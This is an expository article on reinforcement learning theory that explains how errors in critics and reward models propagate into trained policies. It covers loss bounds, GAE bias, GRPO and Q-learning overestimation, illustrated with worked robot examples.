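# How Errors in Learned Value Functions Carry Over into the Policies Trained on Them

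## How a policy is trained on a learned value model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the higher-scoring behavior more likely. The system being trained is called the policy. It is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and chooses an action. Often a second network predicts the scores, because the real result arrives late, varies a lot between attempts, or depends on a human judgment too expensive to collect millions of times.

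A value model is any learned model whose scores are used to train a policy. Those scores are approximations, whether the model is a critic, which predicts how much reward a policy will collect from some point onward, or a reward model, which scores a finished piece of work such as a chatbot's answer.

### Returns, values and advantages

At each step $t$, the policy $\pi$ receives a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment returns a numerical reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. In a video game, the state might be the screen and the action a button press. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that many implementations instead treat the whole answer as a single action.

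The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given step on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually uses $\gamma = 1$ because the whole answer matters.

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if $\pi$ chooses every action. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is positive when $a$ is better than the policy's average in that state.

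Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction and $\gamma = 0.9$. Turning left earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Turning right earns nothing and leads to a corridor, where one more step earns 2 and ends the run. Then $Q(\text{left}) = 1$ and $Q(\text{right}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If the policy turns each way half the time, the junction's value is $V = 1.4$, and the advantages are −0.4 for left and +0.4 for right. If the policy always turned right, the junction's value would be 1.8. Because a state's value depends on the policy, a critic goes out of date as the policy improves.

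### Fitting a critic

In practice nobody knows these numbers, so the critic has to estimate them from experience. The direct method uses Monte Carlo targets. It runs the policy to the end of the episode, computes the return that followed each state, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap $(\hat V(s_t) - G_t)^2$, where the hat marks an estimate. These targets are right on average but noisy. For the half-and-half robot, each return from the junction is either 1 or 1.8, while the critic should learn their average, 1.4.

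The alternative rests on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one state to the value of the next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows. A learner can therefore take one step, look up the critic's estimate for the state it reaches, and train toward $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$. This is bootstrapping. The gap between the current estimate and that target is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

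$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Bootstrapping removes much of the noise and does not have to wait for the run to end, but its targets contain the critic's own mistakes. If the critic puts the corridor at 1 instead of 2, the target for a right turn comes out at 0.9 instead of 1.8. A small TD error at the junction would then mean only that the critic's estimate there is close to this wrong target. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls bootstrapping from a neural network that is itself changing the central difficulty of deep Q-networks (DQN), the method that learned to play Atari games from pixels. One standard remedy is a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the targets.

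DQN is a form of Q-learning, so it estimates the value of the optimal policy rather than the current one. Its target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$, tends to be too high because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates.

### Fitting a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a different kind of data. People find it hard to put a number on an answer and much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on a difference in scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$,

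$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the collected comparisons. If the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, it gives the human's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The network is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Lambert reports that developers mostly train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

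The loss contains only differences between scores, so the data cannot fix their absolute level. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this point in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons pair answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and nothing to the scores for another would leave the fit just as good. A score of 3 on a poetry request and a score of 2 on a tax question are therefore not comparable on this evidence alone.

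A critic normally keeps learning from the current policy's attempts, while a reward model usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons and then stays frozen, even as the policy starts producing answers unlike the ones people compared. Developers can also update the reward model during training. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an iterative variant of its training method that retrains the reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10 percent older data.

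### Four routes from a score to a policy

The simplest use of a value model is to pick the action it scores highest. Q-learning does this with $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat Q(s,a)$, apart from some random exploration. There is no separate policy to train, so a change in $\hat Q$ affects the choice immediately if it changes which action scores highest, and otherwise has no effect on it. Best-of-n selection applies the same rule to finished answers. A language model samples $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one, with no change to the language model's weights. A larger $n$ makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, but it also creates more chances to select a bad answer that the reward model overrates.

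Picking the maximum is awkward when actions are continuous, as with the torques on a robot's joints. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) gets around this by training a policy network $\mu_\theta(s)$, with weights $\theta$, that outputs one action, and by using the critic's slope to improve it:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\,\nabla_a \hat Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\; \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\,\right]$$

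$J$ is the policy's expected return. The update finds which small change to the action would raise the critic's score, then changes the policy's weights so that its action moves that way. This direction depends on the critic's slope near the current action. If the critic's scores are 10 points too high everywhere, the direction is still exactly right. But the slope can point the wrong way even when the scores are accurate to within a tenth of a point.

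Policy-gradient methods do not differentiate the critic at all. They sample actions, estimate the advantage of each, and make actions more or less likely in proportion:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The critic can serve purely as a baseline, a prediction subtracted from the observed return. Any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged and merely alters its noise. The critic has a larger influence once its estimates also stand in for rewards that the learner has not yet observed. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, put both uses on one scale. Their generalized advantage estimator (GAE) adds up TD errors with falling weights:

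$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just the immediate TD error, so it depends heavily on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate critic values cancel, leaving the observed return minus $\hat V(s_t)$. Values in between trade noise against bias, and $\lambda$ also affects how much of the critic's error reaches the policy. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

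Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, combines these advantages with a brake on the size of each update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the sampled action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

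With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage stops improving the clipped objective once the probability has risen by 20 percent, and lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage stops improving it after a 20 percent fall. The clip slows the policy's change but does not correct an advantage with the wrong sign, which can push the policy in the same wrong direction again on the next batch.

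For language models the critic is a heavy burden. It is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It must also predict a value at every token, although the reward model usually scores only the last one, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives as a reason why an accurate critic may be hard to train. That paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a group average. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same question, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token of answer $i$ receives the advantage

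$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one answer in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. With one correct answer in 64, the group size in the original experiments, the correct answer's advantage rises to about 7.9. Lambert describes a dispute over whether this extra weight on lopsided groups is a distortion or a useful signal from hard questions, and some variants leave out the division by the standard deviation. The formula is still in use. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) states it in the same form and says the critic is removed to reduce computation. GRPO with a learned reward model still trains the policy on a learned value model. If the reward comes instead from a checker that tests a mathematical answer or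 runs a program, there is no learned value model, though the checker can have faults of its own.

The remaining method is imitation. In rejection sampling, a form of distillation, the policy generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the policy is then trained to reproduce the top-ranked answers by supervised learning. The scores affect only which answers enter the training set, so it makes no difference whether an answer wins narrowly or by a wide margin. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four answers each, keeping the best answer per prompt yields one training example for every prompt, while keeping the five best overall yields two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. The second rule compares scores across prompts, a comparison that pairwise preference data do not determine.

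Distillation can also train the student to match a teacher's probabilities rather than selected outputs. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, the teacher scores each token, and $\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$ replaces the advantage. The teacher is not strictly a value model, but if it was trained with a faulty reward model, the student can inherit the resulting errors without being trained on that reward model itself.

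RLHF normally adds one more term, the KL penalty, to keep the policy near its starting point. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the policy before reinforcement learning, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the loss. Liu and colleagues show that the exact optimum $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 7.4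 at $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty thus limits how strongly the policy follows the reward model, but it doesn't account for where the reward model is wrong.

### When the value model is wrong

Suppose the robot takes the turn with the higher estimate. If the critic's estimate for the corridor is 1.5 instead of 2, turning right scores 1.35, which is still more than the 1 for turning left, so the robot loses nothing. If the estimate is 1, turning right scores 0.9, so the robot turns left and its return falls by 0.8, from 1.8 to 1. Even in a problem with two choices, the size of an error does not determine how much return the robot loses.

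A value model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how its errors affect the policy. Liu and colleagues argue for measuring how much true value is lost at the output that optimization selects, which may well have been rare or absent in the value model's training data. So the evidence has to show whether errors in the value model make the policy worse, by how much, and how anyone could tell.

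Each kind of evidence about how value errors affect a policy has limits. A proof establishes what must happen, or the worst that can happen, under stated assumptions, but not how closely a real network meets them. Changing the value model while holding the rest of training fixed, then comparing the resulting policies, can establish cause for the tasks and model sizes tested. Comparing a critic's predictions with the returns a policy actually obtains measures the size of the error, but not its effect on the policy. Observing a finished system can prove that a failure occurs in practice, though usually without determining which of several possible causes produced it.

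## What is proved about the cost of a wrong value function

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if a learned value function is nearly right in every state, a policy that always takes the action that looks best under it can lose only a limited amount of reward. They wanted to know whether small errors in approximate values could produce arbitrarily bad behavior, which would have been a serious objection to replacing exact lookup tables with learned approximations.

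### Acting on slightly wrong values

Let $V^*(s)$ be the optimal value of state $s$, which is the expected return from $s$ under the best possible policy. Suppose an estimate $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state. The greedy policy $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')]$. Computing this requires the rewards and the distribution of the next state $s'$ for each action.

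Define the loss $L(s) = V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)$, and let $z$ be the state where it is largest. Let $a$ be the optimal action at $z$ and $b$ the action that the greedy policy takes. The policy chose $b$, so $b$ must look at least as good as $a$:

$$r(z,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_a[\hat V(s')] \;\le\; r(z,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b[\hat V(s')]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages over the states that action $a$ can lead to. Replacing $\hat V$ with $V^*$ changes each side by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, and the left side then equals $V^*(z)$:

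$$V^*(z) \;\le\; r(z,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b[V^*(s')] + 2\gamma\varepsilon$$

The greedy policy really obtains $V^{\hat\pi}(z) = r(z,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b[V^{\hat\pi}(s')]$. Subtracting this from both sides gives

$$L(z) \;\le\; 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b[L(s')] \;\le\; 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L(z)$$

because no state has a larger loss than $z$. Solving for $L(z)$ gives the bound:

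$$L(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every state } s$$

If the learner estimates action values instead, it compares $\hat Q(z,a)$ with $\hat Q(z,b)$ directly. The error is then not discounted, so $2\gamma\varepsilon$ becomes $2\varepsilon$ and the bound becomes $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In both cases the policy loses at most about twice the error at each step, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing these losses over time.

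With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss can reach 1.98, or 2 for action values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) interprets the factor of 198 to mean that a 1 percent value error causes at most a 198 percent error in policy value, but the theorem relates absolute amounts, not percentages. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can range from 0 to 100. An error of 0.01 is then 0.01 percent of the range, and the loss can reach about 2 percent of it. An error of 1 percent of the range would give a bound of 198, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100.

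A small example shows that the loss can get that large. A robot can drive to a dock, where it rests forever with a reward of 0, or wait where it is, with a reward of −0.0197 per step. Driving also has a reward of 0, so both places have an optimal value of 0. Suppose the critic estimates the value of the robot's current position as +0.01 and the dock's as −0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting scores $-0.0197 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = -0.0098$, and driving scores $0.99 \times (-0.01) = -0.0099$. The robot therefore waits, and because the comparison is the same at every step, it waits forever, for a total discounted loss of 1.97.

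*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the bound for objectives that replace the expected value of the next state with a measure of risk. But as Singh and Yee point out, a small loss in discounted return can be a large failure. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away and $\gamma = 0.95$, a policy that never reaches the goal loses just 0.006.

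### Repeated rounds of improvement

Most training does not start from an estimate of the optimal values. It estimates the value of the current policy, improves the policy, and then estimates again. The idealized version is approximate policy iteration, in which each new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ is greedy with respect to an estimate of $V^{\pi_k}$ that is within $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Let $L_k$ be the largest loss of policy $\pi_k$ in any state. One round then satisfies

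$$L_{k+1} \;\le\; \gamma L_k + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Without errors, each round would shrink the loss by at least a factor of $\gamma$. With errors, each round can also add a fresh loss as large as the entire Singh and Yee bound. Repeating the inequality makes the long-run loss at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this bound is 198, a hundred times the earlier figure. Scherrer and Lesner (2012) write in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that people commonly believe the bound is conservative in practice. But it is the best possible in general, and the example that attains it shows where the extra factor comes from.

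States 1, 2, 3 and so on lie in a row. The agent can move one state toward state 1 with no penalty, or stay and incur a penalty that grows with the state's number. It should always move. Suppose the current policy wrongly stays in state $k$ forever. Under that policy, moving from $k+1$ to $k$ is bad because the agent will get stuck there. If the critic's estimate is too low by $\varepsilon$ at state $k$ and too high by $\varepsilon$ at state $k+1$, staying in $k+1$ looks as good as moving. The next policy can therefore stay in $k+1$ forever instead, at a slightly higher penalty. The critic is wrong in only two states per round, but over many rounds the agent can get stuck in higher and higher states, until the penalty it incurs at every step approaches $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

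The sequence of policies never converges in this example. Scherrer (2007) explains in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* that the bound drops to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the sequence does converge. Scherrer and Lesner also get close to that bound without convergence by cycling through the policies from many rounds instead of running only the last one.

### Errors that are small on average

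All of these bounds take $\varepsilon$ to be the largest error in any state. Fitting a critic reduces an average error over the states in the data, which doesn't control the largest error, because a network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a few states.

Concentrability coefficients bridge the gap. They measure how much more often a policy could visit a state than the training data do. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of states in the data. A simple version is

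$$C(\nu) = \max_{s,a,s'} \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\nu(s')}$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The policy iteration bound still holds if the average absolute error under $\nu$ replaces $\varepsilon$, provided that $C(\nu)$ multiplies the result. Suppose one state makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data, the critic is wrong by 10 there, and it is exact everywhere else. The average error is only 0.001. But if some action leads to that state with certainty, $C(\nu)$ is at least 10,000, and the product is at least 10. The guarantee is then no better than if the critic were wrong by 10 everywhere. If the data omit a reachable state altogether, the coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee.

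This version is demanding because the data must cover everything that any action could reach. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares several coefficients, the least demanding of which requires coverage only of the states that an optimal policy visits. Conservative policy iteration has a guarantee in terms of that coefficient because it mixes only a little of each new greedy policy into the old one. Ordinary approximate policy iteration has no such guarantee, so the guarantee for the conservative method can be arbitrarily better. However, the conservative method may need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, while the ordinary method needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. PPO's clip also slows changes to the policy, but Rawat notes that it trades theoretical guarantees for computational simplicity.

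*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) gives a counterexample in which approximate policy iteration ends at the worse of two deterministic policies, whatever policy it starts from. This happens even though the critic can represent values that make the optimal policy greedy and can have zero error on the states that policy visits.

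There is also no simple way to find the coefficient for a real dataset. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one version depends on the optimal policy, which the learner doesn't know.

### Errors that cost nothing

The Singh and Yee proof compares two actions, so only the difference between the errors at the states they lead to matters. $2\varepsilon$ can therefore be replaced by the largest error minus the smallest, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Scherrer's 2007 bounds use this difference, called the span of the error. If the critic's estimates are 10 points too high in every state, the span is zero and the greedy policy is still optimal.

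The shift has to apply to every state, including the end of an episode. Learners normally fix the value of a finished episode at zero. A critic that is 10 points too high everywhere else then overstates the value of continuing relative to stopping by 10 points, before discounting, which can change the policy.

For action values the condition is weaker. Adding any amount $c(s)$ to the values of all the actions in a state leaves their order unchanged, even if $c(s)$ differs between states. Likewise, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores of all its answers leaves their order unchanged. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, subtract each prompt's average from its scores and show that the remaining error, together with coverage of the relevant answers, is enough to bound the loss of a policy that picks the top-scoring answer. They also compare fitting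 scores directly with fitting differences between scores. Fitting differences removes the bias from disturbances that depend only on the prompt, but it can be noisier, and for linear models neither method is always better.

Errors that do vary between actions are harmless when they are small enough. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the gap between the best and second-best optimal action values in a state. If every estimate there is off by less than $\Delta(s)/2$, the best action still scores highest, because its estimate is less than $\Delta(s)/2$ too low and every other estimate is less than $\Delta(s)/2$ too high. If this holds in every state, the greedy policy is optimal. At the robot's junction the gap is 0.8, so any errors below 0.4 are safe. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the earlier corridor estimate of 1.5 made the value of the right turn 0.45 too low without changing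 the robot's choice.

Gaps also explain why moderate errors often do little damage. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) observes that confusing two actions is unlikely when the gap between them is large, and that choosing the wrong one loses little value when the gap is small. Errors do harm mainly when they are about as large as the gap and neither is small. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) adds an exception. Bootstrapping can carry errors from one state to another, so a clearly bad action can look best if it leads into a region whose value the critic badly overestimates. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changes the learning rule to widen the gaps without changing which policy is optimal, and reports that greedy policies perform much better as a result.

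Methods such as DDPG depend even more directly on differences between action values. Zerouali and Tweed (2023) show in *Error Bounds and Dynamics of Bootstrapping in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* that these methods need the critic's slope to be accurate, not its values. Critics learn by reducing the Bellman error (the average TD error), which is only loosely related to the value error. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves that if the largest Bellman error is $\kappa$, the largest value error can be anywhere from $\kappa/(1+\gamma)$ to $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$.

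A value function with smaller errors can still have larger errors in the differences between successive values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a Bellman error of +0.01 at every step of a long run adds up to a value error of 1. This value error is the same at every step, so the differences are correct. If the Bellman error instead alternates between +0.01 and −0.01, the value error is only about 0.005, or 200 times smaller, but it changes sign at every step, so the differences are off by about 0.01. Zerouali and Tweed conclude that smoothing out the rapid fluctuations in the Bellman error may improve the policy even if the Bellman error gets larger overall.

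### How a critic's error enters an advantage estimate

For the advantage estimates in PPO and related methods, the effect of a critic's error has an exact formula. Let $e(s) = \hat V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error for the current policy, with $e = 0$ at the end of the episode. Each TD error then changes by $\gamma e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$. With GAE's weights, the estimated advantage therefore shifts by

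$$\sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big[\gamma e(s_{t+l+1}) - e(s_{t+l})\big]$$

Every later state appears twice in this sum, once with weight $\gamma(\gamma\lambda)^l$ and once with weight $-(\gamma\lambda)^{l+1}$. Collecting the terms gives

$$-e(s_t) \;+\; \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, e(s_{t+l+1})$$

At $\lambda = 1$ only $-e(s_t)$ remains, which is an error in a baseline. Its contribution to the expected policy gradient is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

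$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[e(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = e(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = e(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the junction example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number, and raising it makes a right turn more likely. When both turns are equally likely, a sampled right turn changes the number by half its advantage, and a sampled left turn changes it by minus half its advantage. With the correct critic, the advantages are +0.4 for right and −0.4 for left, so every sample raises the number by 0.2. If the critic values the junction at 2.4 instead of 1.4, the advantages become −0.6 and −1.4. A sampled right turn then lowers the number by 0.3, and a sampled left turn raises it by 0.7. The average change is still 0.2, so the critic's error only adds noise, even though it flips the sign of one advantage.

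The result applies to the plain policy gradient. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, and once the policy has changed, clipping affects positive and negative advantages differently. An error in the baseline can then change the expected update as well as its variance.

When $\lambda < 1$, errors in the values of later states also affect the advantage estimate. These errors do not cancel, because the action helps determine which states come next. Suppose the critic's value is correct for the junction but is 1 instead of 2 for the corridor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimated advantage of turning right is $0.4 - 0.9(1-\lambda)$, while the estimate for turning left is still correct because that turn ends the run.

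| $\lambda$ | Right | Left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| 0.95 | +0.355 | −0.40 | +0.755 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.40 | +0.35 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The advantage of turning right becomes negative once $\lambda$ drops below about 0.56. The expected update still favors right, but more weakly, because left looks worse. The update reverses only when $\lambda$ drops below about 0.11. Below that value, collecting more runs makes the robot more certain to learn the wrong turn, unless the critic improves. A critic that keeps learning would normally correct itself, but the robot gathers less evidence about the corridor as it turns right less often.

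At $\lambda = 0.95$ the mistake barely matters in this example, because the critic is wrong about only one state. An error shared by many states is more serious. If one action leads to a long stretch of states that the critic overvalues by the same amount, the weights on these errors add up to $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ this is 0.83, so most of the error reaches the advantage.

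Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than variance because more samples average out noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. In *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023) prove a related lower bound for training that starts from a good policy. Under their assumptions, the gap to the optimal policy stays above zero if the biases in the updates are not negligible.

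Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, makes the same distinction by calling a value model a critic only if the method bootstraps from it. An action-dependent error can also be harmless in special cases. Rawat describes a condition on the critic's features, called compatibility, under which the part of the action value the critic cannot fit does not affect the policy gradient.

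Setting $\lambda = 1$ does not protect against an error in the reward itself. If a reward model scores an answer two points too high, those points are part of the return that the policy is trained to maximize, and subtracting even a perfect baseline does not remove them from the objective. The policy gradient is then an accurate gradient of the wrong objective, and better optimization raises that objective further.

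### What the bounds leave out

The greedy bounds cover the worst case, in which errors fall where they do the most harm. A real critic's errors may be much less damaging. The bounds also don't account for patterns in the errors, such as the bias toward overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. And they apply to policies that switch completely to the action with the highest estimated value, while PPO changes its policy in small steps.

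A more basic difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ is unknown. Measuring it would require the optimal values, which would make the critic unnecessary. Running the current policy repeatedly from the same state can show the critic's error for that policy, but not its distance from $V^*$. Singh and Yee also state that their theorem does not show that learning will find a good approximation.

The Bellman error for the optimal policy can be computed without knowing $V^*$, because it compares $\hat V(s)$ with the best one-step lookahead from $s$. If its largest absolute value over all states is $\kappa$, the greedy policy's loss is at most $2\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, a result by Williams and Baird that Scherrer cites. In a small problem with known rules, a computer can check every state and guarantee the bound. For a robot's camera images or a chatbot's conversations, it can check only a sample, and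 the largest error may be in a state that the sample missed.

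## What is proved about overestimation

Because Q-learning's target contains a maximum, it can be too high on average even if the critic's errors average zero. Let $a^*$ be the best action in a state. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for $a^*$, so if that estimate is right on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,a^*)\big] = Q^*(s,a^*)$$

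The two sides are equal only if no other action's estimate ever exceeds that of $a^*$. A target that averages the next values over the policy's action probabilities has no such bias if those probabilities do not depend on the same errors. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a test in which Q-learning converged to values above the optimal ones when zero-mean noise was added to the next state's values.

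### The optimizer's curse

The effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85.

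The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the true values are 1 apart, and at 0.07 when they are 3 apart. Disappointment here is the winning estimate minus the true value of the chosen option. Overestimation in Q-learning is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option, so it is smaller whenever noise sometimes leads to the wrong choice.

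Overestimation gets worse as the number of actions increases. For $M$ equally good actions and normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, *QSIM* (2026) gives an upper bound on the bias of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$. This bound grows slowly with $M$, but $M$ can grow very fast when several agents act together. For one agent with five actions, the bound is $1.8\sigma$. Ten such agents have almost 10 million joint actions, and the bound is $5.7\sigma$.

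### From one update to a whole path

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias in a single Q-learning update. Suppose the next state offers $n$ equally good actions, and the error in each estimate is independent and uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The $n$ errors cut this interval into $n+1$ pieces, each with an average length of $2\varepsilon/(n+1)$. The largest error lies one piece below the top, so on average it is

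$$c = \varepsilon - \frac{2\varepsilon}{n+1} = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The target multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$, so the average overestimation is $\gamma c$. With five actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 4/6 = 0.06$.

Average overestimation is largest when all actions are equally good. If the best action's true value exceeds the second best's by more than $2\varepsilon$, the best action always gets the highest estimate and the average overestimation is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimation to be close to the worst case in navigation tasks, because many movements lead to almost equally good places, and close to zero in games, because few moves are good.

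When all the actions in a state are equally good, errors in their estimated values don't affect the reward from choosing among them, but they can lead to a wrong choice one step earlier. Suppose one turn leads a robot to a room with five exits worth 1 each, and the other to a corridor with a single exit worth 1.05. The correct values of the two turns are 0.9 and 0.945. With the errors above, the targets average 0.96 for the room and 0.945 for the corridor, so the robot learns to prefer the room merely because it has more exits.

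Bootstrapping can compound the bias along a path. Let the last step to a goal earn a reward of 1 and all other steps earn nothing, and suppose every update adds the full overestimation. With five actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, each earlier value is 0.95 times the sum of the next value and 0.067:

| Steps before the final one | Correct value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
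| 1 | 0.950 | 1.013 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 1.026 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 1.038 |

States farther from the goal now have higher estimated values, so a robot that follows these values moves away from the goal. This happens whenever $\gamma > 1/(1+c)$, which is 0.9375 here. A discount factor below this threshold would restore the correct order by making the values fall faster with distance.

On long paths, however, a low discount factor causes a different problem. Thrun and Schwartz considered a path of length $L$ on which the learner already has every value right except the first. The correct difference between the first two values is $\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^L$, and one overestimation of $\gamma c$ must not exceed it. Dividing by $\gamma$ gives the condition

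$$\gamma^{L-2}(1-\gamma) \ge c$$

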